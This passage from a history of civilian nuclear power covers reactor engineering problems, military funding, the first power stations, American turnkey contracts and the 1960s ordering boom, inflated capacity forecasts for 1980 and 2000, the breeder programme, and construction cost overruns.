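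Fuel that had to run hot for years was much harder to design. Uranium metal swells under radiation and corrodes in hot water, and fission fills it with intensely radioactive fragments. Each piece therefore needs a sealed metal jacket, or cladding, that conducts heat, resists the coolant and absorbs few neutrons. Aluminium was good enough at Hanford. The US Navy's engineers used zirconium in hot water, and the British used a magnesium alloy called Magnox in hot carbon dioxide. The Shippingport project also developed fuel made of uranium oxide, a ceramic that withstands hot water much better than the metal does. Nearly all water-cooled reactors later used it.

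Radiation also damages the rest of the reactor. Neutrons knock atoms out of place in steel and graphite, which can harden, swell or crack after years of exposure. Engineers could learn almost nothing about this from a pile running at 200 W. The AEC started its Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho in March 1952, more than nine years after Fermi's experiment, mainly to expose samples of fuel and structural materials to intense radiation, according to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, a history by Department of Energy historians (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986).

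Operators also had to be able to stop a large reactor quickly and keep it cool afterwards. At Calder Hall, electromagnets held up control rods of boron steel and could release them at once in an emergency. More than two metres of concrete surrounded the pressure vessel to protect the staff, as EBSCO's *First Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Opens* describes. But dropping the rods stops only the chain reaction. The fission fragments in the fuel continue to decay, giving off about 6% of the reactor's full heat at first and over 1% an hour later. A reactor that produces 200 MW of heat at full power still produces about 12 MW just after shutdown, enough to melt fuel if the cooling fails.

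Fuel supply limited the choice of reactor design. Natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water, because the hydrogen absorbs too many neutrons. The United States had built enrichment plants for its bombs, so its engineers could use enriched fuel with ordinary water. Britain and France had no enrichment plants at first and chose graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons.

Solving these problems required no new physics, but together they took years. In a list that the Breakthrough Journal reprints, Admiral Rickover wrote that reactors on paper were small, cheap and quick to build, while real ones were late, heavy, expensive and troubled by corrosion, and needed "an immense amount of development on apparently trivial items".

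### Military money and military priorities

Tybout's *The Public Investment in Atomic Power Development* puts the AEC's spending on reactor development from January 1947 to June 1955 at $793 million. Of this, $369 million went to military and classified projects and only $79 million directly to civilian power. The other $344 million paid for testing stations and general engineering that served both.

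The civilian share depends on how the common costs are divided. If they are divided in proportion to each side's direct operating costs, civilian power accounts for $155 million, or a fifth of the total. If they are split equally, it accounts for $252 million, or nearly a third. An equal split is defensible. Lawrence Hafstad, who ran reactor development at the AEC, told Congress in 1952 that designers had to do much the same work whether a power reactor was for civilian or military use. Even with an equal split, military purposes account for about two-thirds of the money.

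These sums leave out the weapons plants. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) reports that after the Korean War began in 1950, the AEC spent $3 billion in three years on new factories and reactors for bomb materials. Weapons also had priority for uranium. Holl and colleagues write that uranium was too scarce for civilian power reactors before about 1952, and that the country had enough to promote peaceful uses abroad only by 1954.

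The shortage of uranium helps explain why the first electricity came from a breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses. The AEC had funded EBR-I (Experimental Breeder Reactor I) in 1947 as one of four new reactors, along with one for the Navy. On 20 December 1951 Walter Zinn's team from Argonne National Laboratory drew what Buck calls a "token amount of electricity" from EBR-I. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* puts the output at 100 kilowatts. Among the steps set out earlier, this counts only as first electricity, because EBR-I was never meant to supply a grid.

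The Soviet Union was the first to supply nuclear electricity to a grid, in June 1954, from a 5 MW plant at Obninsk, near Moscow. The plant was about fifty times as powerful as EBR-I but still very small for a power station. American Heritage attributes the American delay to the effort that went into the atomic arsenal. This can be only part of the explanation, because the Soviet Union and Britain were also building bombs. The United States also had less need for nuclear electricity. It exported oil, and its power stations generated electricity for under a cent per kilowatt-hour.

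Britain's first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, was also a weapons plant. Taylor (2016) recounts in *August 27, 1956* that the government decided in 1947 to build atomic bombs and needed plutonium because it had no enriched uranium. In late 1951 officials planned a small pilot reactor to make both power and plutonium, and the following year they replaced that plan with one for a full-scale plant at Calder Hall. Grace's Guide, an industrial history site, explains that the designers then shifted the balance towards plutonium, which left less heat for making steam. They paid for larger boilers and turbines to get as much electricity as they could from the remaining heat.

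Calder Hall joined the national grid on 27 August 1956, and the Queen opened it that October. Its main purpose was to produce plutonium, and contemporaries said so openly. In November 1955, a report on the site in *The Engineer* had already described the electricity as a by-product of plutonium production. A book by Kenneth Jay, which the government's research establishment published for the opening, acknowledged that the civilian programme depended to some extent on the military one. *Letter sent to the Daily Mail* (Lowry, 2016) quotes the passage.

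Plutonium also made the economic forecasts look better. In February 1956 the minister R. A. Butler told Parliament that Britain's first commercial nuclear stations, due in 1960–61, would produce electricity for about 0.6 pence a unit, roughly the cost from a new coal or oil plant (Hansard (1956)). At the exchange rate of the time, that was $7 per MWh, the same as Mayer's figure for conventional power in America. But Butler's estimate was a net cost, after deducting income from the stations' plutonium. When a member asked in June what plutonium price it assumed, Butler referred him to a paper from the previous year's Geneva conference and gave no figure, according to Hansard. The promised parity with coal therefore depended on a buyer, most likely the government, continuing to pay a good price for plutonium.

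### Shippingport: a plant that nobody expected to pay

The first large American station began as a reactor for an aircraft carrier. Westinghouse had started work on it when the Eisenhower administration cancelled it as too expensive. In July 1953 the AEC authorized a plan to save the project by removing its naval features and turning it into a power station. The AEC left Rickover in charge because his naval team offered the quickest and surest way to get a full-scale plant.

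Some of those involved questioned building a full-scale plant that had "no chance of generating power at an economic cost", in the words of Holl and colleagues. Most of the doubts disappeared after the Duquesne Light Company of Pittsburgh offered to provide the site and the turbine, contribute $5 million towards the reactor, run the plant and buy the steam. Congress's auditors also found that the AEC wanted to show that a reactor could work as part of a utility's system, and had not expected the electricity to be competitive (GAO's *Operating Cost and Environmental Radiation Monitoring at the Shippingport Atomic Power Station*).

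According to Tybout, the AEC planned to spend $40 million on the reactor and its equipment and $45 million on related research, and Duquesne's generating equipment would cost about $9 million. Without the research, the 60 MW plant would cost more than $800 per kilowatt, six times the $135 for a conventional plant. The final cost was higher. GAO put the government's spending on building the nuclear part at $59.5 million and Duquesne's construction spending at $25.3 million.

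The reactor started on 2 December 1957, fifteen years to the day after Fermi's, and sent power to Pittsburgh 16 days later. Time magazine reported that the electricity would cost as much as $65 per MWh, compared with $4 from coal plants in the Ohio Valley and a national average of $7 to $8. Duquesne paid the government $8 per MWh for the steam alone, twice the full price of local coal power.

Some of this gap is due to location, since Pittsburgh sits on one of the cheapest coal supplies in the world. But Shippingport's electricity still cost eight times the national average price of power. Time also reported that Duquesne planned to use the plant only at peak demand, which would keep its capacity factor low.

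Shippingport succeeded as an experiment. It could go from zero to 20 MW in one minute, while a modern coal unit nearby took 110 minutes to reach 35 MW, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atoms on the Grid!*. In 1958 it twice ran at full power for 1,000 hours. The plant showed that a large water-cooled reactor could serve a utility reliably, but the question of cost was left to later plants.

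### The American demonstration programme, 1954–1962

Shippingport was the largest part of a five-year programme that the AEC announced in 1954. The other four parts were small experiments with different designs. One let water boil inside the reactor, one was a fast breeder, one used graphite and liquid sodium, and one, called "homogeneous", used fuel dissolved in liquid. The AEC did not yet know which design would be cheapest. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then allowed private companies to own reactors, and the AEC invited them to build some.

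Under the Power Demonstration Reactor Program, which opened in January 1955, companies would design, own and run the plants. The AEC would lend them fuel without interest for seven years, do some research for them free and pay them for other research. The AEC received four proposals, worth about $150 million in total, and the companies offered to pay 80% to 90% of that.

The investment is surprising, because W. Kenneth Davis, who had succeeded Hafstad at the AEC, said that April that nobody knew how to build a nuclear plant that could produce power for much less than two to three times the cost of conventional power. Tybout doubted that patents could justify the investment and thought state regulation of electricity prices explained it better, because a utility could pass its costs on to customers if the regulator agreed.

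For example, General Electric agreed to build Dresden 1 near Chicago for $45 million, or $250 per kilowatt at the planned 180 MW. Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, would record $30 million of this as ordinary plant and could earn a return on it. It would share the other $15 million with six more utilities and the engineering firm Bechtel, and the three Illinois utilities had permission to charge their shares to operating expenses over five years. The group later withdrew from the AEC's programme and built the plant privately. Tybout objected that this arrangement put the risk of the research on electricity customers, while the public was likely to benefit less than it did from federal research, because utilities lacked the AEC's means of spreading what they learned and its duty to serve the public interest.

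Yankee Rowe had broader backing, from twelve New England companies, and stayed in the programme. The AEC at first found its proposal unacceptable but later approved it. Both plants used light water and were about three times the size of Shippingport. Although privately owned, they were demonstration plants in the sense used here.

Many Democrats in Congress thought this too slow. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the government build six large nuclear plants itself, and Gore warned that losing the race to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic". The bill passed the Senate but failed in the House by twelve votes. The bill would have given the country more reactors and more experience, but it would also have committed the government to six plants that, at the costs Davis described, could not compete.

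The AEC instead held a second round, for small reactors that it hoped would sell abroad, and then a third. In 1960 it set a target of competitive nuclear power by 1968 in parts of the country where fuel was expensive. By August 1962 it was asking for plants of at least 400 MW, and all three that resulted used pressurized water. That November it told President Kennedy that light-water reactors were "on the threshold of economic competitiveness". It also admitted that its 1950s programmes had left the nuclear industry with too much capital and too little work.

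### Did the Navy lock the industry into light water?

The economist Robin Cowan made the best-known case that light-water reactors won largely because the Navy adopted them early and spent heavily on them. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990) starts from the theory that when technologies improve with use, one that gets an early lead can take the whole market, even if another would have been better. Cowan argues that light water was probably inferior to some of its rivals.

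Suppose, for example, that the first reactor of type A costs 100, the first of type B would cost 90, and both have a learning rate of 10%. If the Navy pays for eight of type A, the eighth, after three doublings, costs 100 × 0.9³, or about 73. A utility choosing between type A at 73 and type B at 90 will choose type A, and so will the next one. Type B would have been 10% cheaper for the same number built, but too few are bought to show this.

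The Navy gave light water an advantage. A submarine needs a compact reactor, but compactness matters much less on land. Water allows a compact design because it slows neutrons over a short distance. The naval programme also paid for much of the work on fuel and materials, and trained the engineers at Westinghouse and General Electric who then sold reactors to utilities. According to the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International, light water was not an obvious choice, and gas-cooled reactors had at first seemed likely to dominate.

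But the argument has several problems. The physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed a pressurized-water power reactor in September 1944, before the Navy's programme began. Dresden's boiling-water design came mainly from experiments at Argonne, though it borrowed from naval work on materials. American utilities also had a chance to try other types, and five of the 14 power reactors they ordered between 1953 and 1960 did not use light water, according to *Nuclear Power Development*.

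Several of those did badly. The sodium-graphite reactor at Hallam, Nebraska, ran for little more than a year before core damage forced it to close. Some of the fuel in Fermi-1, the Detroit breeder, melted in 1966. Energy Intelligence uses such failures to argue against reviving similar designs today. A supporter of Cowan could fairly reply that light water had received far more money by then and that first attempts often fail, but there is still no evidence that the alternatives would have been cheaper after equal spending.

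Gas-cooled reactors are a harder case for the theory because they also had an early lead. Calder Hall was on the grid 16 months before Shippingport, and Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make the gas-graphite design a world standard. They made their last sale in 1967, according to the history by Bupp and Derian that Atomic Insights quotes. American diplomacy may have been decisive. Eisenhower strongly supported Euratom, and his administration expected American manufacturers to profit from sales to its members. If so, government backing after 1955 mattered at least as much as the Navy's early start.

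The Navy probably sped up the choice of light water, but it is doubtful that this kept a much cheaper reactor from being adopted. Lock-in also cannot explain why nuclear power was so expensive in the 1950s. When Davis estimated that nuclear power would cost two to three times as much as conventional power, utilities could still choose any design, and he knew of none that would cost much less.

### How long each step took

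EBR-I first produced electricity nine years and 18 days after Fermi's first chain reaction. Obninsk came eleven and a half years after the chain reaction, Calder Hall nearly fourteen, and Shippingport fifteen. Dresden and Yankee Rowe, the first large privately owned stations, came about eighteen years after it.

Much of this time was spent waiting. The AEC authorized Shippingport more than ten and a half years into the fifteen-year period, and building the plant took less than four and a half. Calder Hall took about four years from planning to supplying the grid. Engineers could work much faster when a government put a project first, as at Hanford, though a plutonium reactor was a simpler machine. With more uranium and less demand for weapons, the first power station might have come several years earlier, but its electricity would still have been expensive.

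Some people at the time judged the pace well. In 1945 Henry Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote the official report on the bomb project, expected the industry to grow slowly over many years but thought nuclear power for "special purposes" might arrive within ten years. The Nautilus went to sea within that time, in January 1955. Hafstad predicted in 1954 that nuclear and conventional power would come to cost the same some time between 1959 and 1969. At Geneva in 1955, James Lane of Oak Ridge expected this to happen between 1970 and 1975.

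General Electric sold the Oyster Creek nuclear plant to a New Jersey utility in December 1963 as cheaper than coal. The sale came 21 years after the Chicago pile and twelve years after a reactor first generated electricity. The lower cost was still only a promise, and Oyster Creek did not begin producing power until 1969.

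## 1962–1975: Reactor orders and forecasts of nuclear capacity

After the Oyster Creek sale, American utilities ordered dozens of large reactors before anyone had run one of that size. They relied on prices that the manufacturers were subsidizing, and forecasters based their projections on the orders. By 1974 the AEC expected the United States to have 850 to 1,400 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, but the actual capacity that year was 98 GW.

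### The Oyster Creek price

By 1962 the American reactor business had almost stopped. Small plants cost too much to compete, and utilities would not risk their own money on large ones. According to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978), by the Caltech economists Montgomery and Quirk, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy then set aside $20 million to help pay for two larger plants, San Onofre in California and Connecticut Yankee. Westinghouse built both under turnkey contracts, in which the supplier delivers a finished plant at a fixed price and pays for any overrun. Even after the subsidy, the two plants were priced at about $180 per kilowatt, compared with $110 to $160 for a coal plant.

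In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the 515 MW Oyster Creek plant for $132 per kilowatt without any AEC subsidy. The buyer, Jersey Central, expected the electricity to cost less than $4 per MWh (4 mills per kilowatt-hour) over the plant's life. Six years earlier, Mayer had estimated $10 per MWh for plants built in the 1960s. Resources, the magazine of the institute Resources for the Future, pointed out that the government may still have helped indirectly, because it leased out nuclear fuel and set the price of enrichment.

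The estimate was reasonable at the $132 per kilowatt that General Electric charged. If the owners paid 10% of the construction price each year and the plant ran at a capacity factor of 80%, each kilowatt would have to earn $13.20 a year from 7 MWh, or about $1.90 per MWh. That left roughly $2 per MWh for fuel, staff and repairs. But the plant probably cost General Electric more than $300 per kilowatt to build, and at that figure capital alone would have come to over $4 per MWh.

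### What the suppliers lost

General Electric, Westinghouse and some smaller manufacturers offered similar terms for the next two and a half years. Utilities signed turnkey contracts for 13 plants before General Electric withdrew the offer in June 1966. (The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) puts the number at 14.)

Montgomery and Quirk compared what the utilities reported paying with an AEC contractor's later estimate of what the plants cost to build. The utilities paid $1.25 billion for plants that cost about $2.33 billion. General Electric lost about $608 million on seven of them and Westinghouse $471 million on six. Montgomery and Quirk call these figures educated guesses at best, because the contractor's estimates had often been wrong. However, executives of the two companies also indicated combined losses of around $1 billion. If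 that is right, the manufacturers paid nearly half the cost of the plants.

By one account, General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but break even over the first three plants, as its engineers learned to build more cheaply. The plan was reasonable. If the first plant had cost 20% more than its price, a learning rate of 20% would have been enough. But Oyster Creek seems to have cost $170 million, rather than the $91 million that the utility reported. At that cost, the company would have needed a learning rate of about 62% to break even on the three plants.

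Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the manufacturers meant to mislead anyone. Westinghouse blamed its losses mainly on labour costs, which rose by 30% a year from 1967 compared with about 5% before, and on licensing, the environmental movement and falling productivity. All of these became serious only after the turnkey offers had ended, and the manufacturers had no special knowledge of them. This is good evidence against deception but weaker evidence that the original prices were sound, since nobody had yet built a reactor of this size and the manufacturers had little basis for setting a price.

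The turnkey reactors were in effect demonstration plants, paid for largely by their suppliers. They looked competitive to other utilities because the only costs on public record were the prices the buyers had paid.

### Orders ahead of experience

Utilities ordered no reactors in 1964, seven in 1965, 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. In the first nine months of 1966 they announced more than 17 GW of new nuclear plants, about half of all the steam-electric capacity they planned, according to Resources. The country had about 1 GW of nuclear capacity running at the end of 1966.

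The most persuasive order came from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company that generated three-quarters of its electricity from coal and was close to major coalfields. In June 1966, after a detailed comparison with coal, the TVA ordered two reactors with a combined capacity of more than 2 GW. If reactors could beat coal there, they could presumably beat it almost anywhere. The physicist Alvin Weinberg said that reactors ordered in 1966 would produce electricity for 25% less than coal plants.

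By 1967 utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 MW. When most of them made their decisions, the largest reactor that had been running was the 255 MW Indian Point unit, north of New York City. The two new plants that started up in 1967 produced only 450 and 575 MW. Holl and colleagues conclude that most of the designs rested on extrapolation about safety and reliability. Resources made a similar point about the cost estimates during the boom, stating that the orders rested on "the calculated expectation, not the accomplished demonstration, of competitiveness".

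Most of these buyers also had no price guarantee. Only about six of the reactors ordered in 1966 and one of those ordered in 1967 came with turnkey contracts. General Electric disclosed in its 1966 annual report that commitments it had made to win customers were still reducing its earnings. Stephen Dunn, who had an obvious interest as president of the National Coal Association, correctly said this showed that coal was more competitive than the turnkey prices implied.

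Utilities had other reasons to buy reactors. A reactor protected a company that burned coal or oil against rising fuel prices, and it seemed a clean alternative as air pollution was becoming a political issue. Regulators also let utilities earn a return on the capital they invested, so a plant that cost more to build but less to fuel could be more profitable. Montgomery and Quirk think these advantages could justify a reactor even if it cost slightly more overall. They help explain why utilities took the risk, but not why their cost estimates were so low. Reactors ordered in 1965 and 1966 eventually cost about twice their original estimates, and those ordered in 1968 and finished by the start of 1977 cost about three times theirs.

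### The evidence of 1969

Within three years, there was public evidence that the boom had gone wrong. At the end of June 1969, utilities reported to federal regulators on the large generating units they expected to finish by 1973. Of 53 nuclear units, 22 were late, by an average of nine months. Of 113 units that would burn coal, oil or gas, only 14 were late, by an average of five months. A tenth of the nuclear units were ahead of schedule, by an average of three months, as were a fifth of the others, by an average of four. Across all units of each type, the nuclear ones were on average more than three months late and the conventional ones very slightly early.

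These figures come from the 1969 review in Resources, which also reported the effect on costs. Philip Sporn, the retired president of American Electric Power, calculated that the quoted cost of building an 1,100 MW nuclear unit had risen by 20% between 1967 and early 1969, and the cost of its electricity by over 25%. Conventional plants had also become more expensive, but more slowly. The head of Southern California Edison estimated that delays would add $200 million to $300 million in interest and similar charges over four years.

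Oyster Creek entered commercial service in late December 1969, more than two years behind schedule, after builders found cracks in the welds of its pressure vessel. Its owner had already put off a second reactor in favour of an oil-fired plant. The Babcock & Wilcox factory that made pressure vessels for the main reactor suppliers almost stopped functioning in 1969. Electrical World reported in March 1970 that labour trouble had delayed 28 plants, licensing 25, late pressure vessels 21 and public opposition 16.

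Utilities responded quickly by shifting orders away from reactors. The reactor share of the new capacity they ordered fell from more than half in 1967 to under 40% in 1968 and about 15% in the first nine months of 1969.

The AEC thought the setback would be temporary, and orders did recover. Utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and 37 in 1973, more than in the first boom. Coal had become more expensive after Congress tightened mine-safety law in 1969, and new air-quality rules made coal plants harder to build. The president of Westinghouse Power Systems blamed the delays on the rush of orders in 1966 and 1967, and expected plants to take five years once the industry had worked through those orders. His explanation was reasonable in 1970, but the delays grew longer.

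### Successive forecasts for 1980

*Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article by Goodman and Krymm for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), collected twelve years of forecasts of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980. The table shows each forecast beside the capacity operating when it was made, which comes from Montgomery and Quirk's annual figures. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW.

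| Year of forecast | US capacity running at the end of that year (GW) | Forecast for 1980 (GW) | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 0.6 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 0.8 | 75 | 1.4 |
| 1966 | 1.0 | 95 | 1.8 |
| 1967 | 1.0 | 145 | 2.8 |
| 1970 | 5.0 | 150 | 2.9 |
| 1971 | 8.7 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 1972 | 14.4 | 132 | 2.5 |
| 1974 | 28.4 | 102 | 2.0 |

The oldest forecast, from 1962, was the most accurate. This was partly luck, since the forecasters foresaw neither the surge in orders nor the delays, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. But the later forecasters all did worse, even though they had much more information and two to twelve fewer years to look ahead.

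Between 1964 and 1967 the forecast of nuclear capacity nearly doubled, while operating capacity barely changed. Forecasters had learned about orders and prices, but almost nothing about the performance of large reactors. From 1971 to 1974 operating capacity more than tripled, and the forecast fell by a third.

Utilities were less optimistic than the AEC. In 1969, the middle of the AEC's range for 1980 was about 150 GW, while utilities surveyed by the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade body, forecast 113 GW. Actual capacity in 1980 was less than half the survey's figure. The utilities knew what they had ordered and when they wanted it, but not how many reactors they would delay or cancel.

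The 1974 forecast of 102 GW by 1980 is perhaps the most surprising failure, because it covered only six years. The country had to add about 12 GW a year to meet it. It had just added 9.5 GW in 1974, and more than 130 reactors were somewhere between a permit application and full operation, but it then added only about 4 GW a year.

### Forecasts for 2000

The forecasts for 2000 missed by much more:

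| Forecast | Capacity expected in 2000 (GW) | Actual (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1974, United States | 850–1,400 | 98 |
| AEC, 1974, world | 2,450–3,950 | About 350 |
| IAEA, 1975, world, reference case | 3,600 | About 350 |
| IAEA, 1975, world, hypothetical maximum | 5,300 | About 350 |

The actual American figure comes from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which compares it with another federal forecast, of 1,200 GW. That forecast included almost 700 GW of growth between 1990 and 2000 alone, when American nuclear capacity slightly declined. Even the bottom of the AEC's range exceeded the country's generating capacity from all sources in 2000, which was about 810 GW.

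Both agencies gave ranges. The top of the AEC's range was 65% above the bottom, but actual capacity still fell far below the bottom. The ranges allowed for disagreement about how quickly nuclear power would grow, but not for the possibility that utilities would nearly stop ordering reactors. Tybout's forecast from 1957 was closer. He expected nuclear energy to meet 10% to 20% of American energy needs in 2000, and the actual share was about 8%.

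### The growth arithmetic

By Goodman and Krymm's figures, world nuclear capacity rose 13-fold between 1965 and 1975, from 7.1 GW to 92 GW. That is 3.7 doublings in ten years, or one every 2.7 years on average. Nobody expected this pace to continue until 2000, when it would have brought capacity to about 56,000 GW.

The reference case of 3,600 GW was 39 times the 1975 figure and required capacity to grow by 16% a year for 25 years. Simple extrapolation at 29% a year would have given a figure 15 times higher, so the forecasters had assumed a slowdown, but their forecast was still ten times too high.

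Their starting point was also too high. The 92 GW for 1975 was an expectation, and the world actually finished the year with about 70 GW. From there to 350 GW in 2000, capacity doubled about every 11 years. The error grew with distance:

| Year | IAEA reference case (GW) | Actual, approximately (GW) | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 255 | 133 | 1.9 |
| 1985 | 663 | 246 | 2.7 |
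| 1990 | 1,355 | 318 | 4.3 |
| 2000 | 3,600 | 350 | 10.3 |

In the reference case, the growth rate fell, with capacity doubling every seven years between 1990 and 2000, but that still meant adding about 225 GW a year, or a 1,000 MW reactor every 39 hours for ten years. Even by Goodman and Krymm's figures, the world had added about 14 GW a year in the first half of the 1970s. Forecasters might have noticed the problem if they had asked how many pressure vessels, welders and licensing staff the expansion would take, especially after the breakdown at Babcock & Wilcox.

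### Why the forecasts were too high

Goodman and Krymm expected 3,600 GW of reactors to make up close to 40% of the world's generating capacity, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total in 2000 was about 3,400 GW, and reactors made up about 10% of it. The tenfold error came from overestimating total capacity by a factor of 2.6 and the nuclear share by a factor of nearly four.

**Electricity demand.** Before the oil crisis of 1973, forecasters in industrial countries were confident that electricity use would keep growing by 7% to 8% a year. At 7%, it would have increased more than fivefold between 1975 and 2000. American use only about doubled, leaving it lower than 7% growth would have made it by a factor of 2.6. The effect on reactors was greater than that, because nuclear power could gain its share only through new plants. Apart from replacements, four-fifths of a system's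 capacity is new after it grows fivefold, but only half is new after it doubles.

**Plant cost.** After the oil crisis, nuclear fuel was much cheaper than oil, but its advantage over coal was smaller. Goodman and Krymm put nuclear fuel at no more than $4 per MWh, compared with $16 for oil, which would save a reactor's owner $70 per kilowatt every year. They reasoned that this would repay the extra construction cost within three or four years. But many utilities could burn coal, which Montgomery and Quirk put at about half the price of oil, and the saving over coal would be roughly $23 per kilowatt a year. With a yearly capital charge of 10%, a reactor could cost $700 per kilowatt more than an oil plant before it lost its advantage, but only $230 more than a coal plant. Reactor costs continued to rise steeply after 1970, and high interest rates made reactors harder to finance.

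A new American reactor took about five years to license and build in 1967 and nine years in 1976. That increase alone would remove 85 reactors from the forecast total for 1980, because utilities had placed 221 orders, net of cancellations, by the end of 1975 but only 136 by the end of 1971. Actual delays were even longer. Holl and colleagues count 75 plants on order within four years of the Oyster Creek announcement, with a capacity of over 45 GW, and the country had only slightly more than that running in 1980. Some of the delay came from weak demand. In 1974 utilities postponed 36% of the nuclear units under construction, mostly by choice, because they no longer needed the power so soon.

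**Public opposition.** Opponents could contest a reactor's construction permit at a public hearing. Contested permits took an average of 13.8 months for applications made in 1966 and 40.8 months for those made in 1970. Uncontested permits also slowed, from an average of 8.7 months to 28.3. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the delay before 1970 to overloaded staff and factories.

The comparison understates opponents' influence after that, because they also changed the rules for all reactors. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland persuaded a federal court that the AEC had to consider all of a reactor's environmental effects, not only radiation. By October 1972 the ruling had delayed about 48 plants, according to Electrical World. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that such interventions were the main cause of rising costs after 1970. They concede that some problems would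 have come up anyway, since the AEC's own reviewers often shared the opponents' doubts and some poorly designed plants needed rebuilding.

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and a forecast of rapid growth helped it justify its budget. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that people often make energy forecasts to advance a policy, and that this purpose affects the method. The AEC's 1962 report to President Kennedy, *Civilian Nuclear Power*, is a fair example. The report projected that reactors might generate as much as two-thirds of American electricity by 2000. In his covering letter, the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, acknowledged that the agency had not tried to assess what major research might do for other sources of energy. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, complained that the report did not consider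 nuclear power as part of the country's whole energy supply.

Self-interest does not fully explain the forecasts, because the AEC's cost estimates became more pessimistic than those of utilities. In 1968 it estimated that a 1,000 MW plant would cost about $135 per kilowatt, less than utilities expected, partly because it assumed no inflation. It raised the figure to $250 in 1969, above what utilities were then estimating, and to $350 in January 1971. Yet the forecast of capacity in 1980 hardly changed between 1967 and 1971. The AEC may have assumed that utilities would need the power at almost any price.

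### The breeder decision

The capacity forecasts mattered most to the case for breeder reactors, which promised to stretch the supply of uranium. Light-water reactors extract energy from less than 1% of natural uranium. If the world built thousands of them, it would run short of cheap uranium, and the government would have to develop breeders before then. Seaborg told Kennedy that only breeders would "really solve the problem of adequate energy supply for future generations". Sporn thought the AEC exaggerated the urgency of developing them.

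In November 1965 the AEC gave its highest priority in reactor development to the liquid-metal fast breeder, a design cooled by molten sodium. It weighed the costs and benefits only afterwards, in its 1968 *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program*. In 1971 President Nixon called the breeder the country's best hope for clean and economical energy and asked for a demonstration by 1980. By the 1976 budget, breeder funding had reached $450 million a year, the largest single item in the federal energy programme, according to a summary of the Joint Economic Committee's *Fast breeder reactor program* hearings.

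The expected uranium shortage depended directly on the forecasts of nuclear capacity. In Goodman and Krymm's reference case, countries outside the communist bloc would use 3.8 million tonnes of uranium by 2000, more than the 3.1 million tonnes of known and probable resources at up to $15 a pound. Demand in the year 2000 would be 258,000 tonnes, even with 856 GW of breeders in operation. The world's reactors actually needed about 60,000 tonnes that year, though breeders contributed almost nothing. At that rate, 3.1 million tonnes would last about 50 years.

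The economic case was delicate even if the forecasts were right, because dearer uranium adds little to the price of electricity. Goodman and Krymm calculated that a rise from $15 to $30 a pound would add $1.30 per MWh. All the uranium for a light-water reactor would then cost about $2.60 per MWh, and a breeder could avoid nearly all of it. At a capacity factor of 70%, this saves $16 per kilowatt a year, which would pay for about $160 of extra construction cost at a 10% capital charge. Utilities expected light-water reactors ordered in 1975 to cost nearly $700 per kilowatt. On these assumptions, a breeder that cost over a quarter more would lose money. (The sum leaves out enrichment, which a breeder also avoids, and the reprocessing of spent fuel, which it cannot do without.)

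Early breeders were bound to cost much more than that, so their supporters had to assume that the cost would fall as manufacturers built more of them. A 1976 congressional study disputed this assumption. Light-water reactors, the nearest comparison, had become more expensive as utilities ordered more. The estimated cost of the first large American breeder, the Clinch River demonstration plant in Tennessee, had also risen, from the $700 million reported to Congress in 1973 to over $1.7 billion two years later.

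The number of reactors affected the calculated benefit of a breeder programme in two ways, because the total benefit is the saving per MWh multiplied by the electricity that breeders produce. With a tenth as many reactors, there would be far fewer breeders to spread the research costs over, and each would save less per MWh because uranium would stay cheaper.

Congress was divided over how much to question the breeder programme. Elmer Staats, head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, told the Joint Economic Committee about the rising cost of the demonstration facilities and recommended studying whether the country could use foreign breeder technology. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to limit foreign help to exchanges of information, and held that reviews of the plans should not delay the programme. GAO's *Considerations for Commercializing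 the Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor* later estimated that the country would most likely have four to six commercial-size breeders by 2000, and only if the government decided in the mid-to-late 1980s to go ahead. Congress stopped funding the Clinch River breeder in 1983, and no American utility had a breeder in 2000.

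## 1970–2026: What fission plants cost and how much they changed

American utilities finished most of the reactors from the ordering boom between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. The reactors took about twice as long to build as planned and cost two to four times the planned amount, adjusted for inflation. France bought nearly identical plants through a single utility, and its costs also rose, but more slowly. By 1990 France made about three-quarters of its electricity from fission, the largest share of any big economy, but its income per head had grown no faster than its neighbours'.

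### Estimated and final costs of 75 American plants

In 1986 the US government's energy statisticians compared what utilities had expected to pay with what they paid. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* covers 75 plants that utilities began between 1966 and 1977 and expected to have running by the end of 1986. The table gives overnight costs in 1982 dollars, so neither interest nor general inflation can explain the overruns. (Prices have roughly tripled since 1982.)

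| Construction began | Plants | First estimate ($/kW) | Final cost ($/kW) | Final divided by estimate | Expected months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 3.2 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 | 68 | 132 |
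| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 | 74 | 112 |

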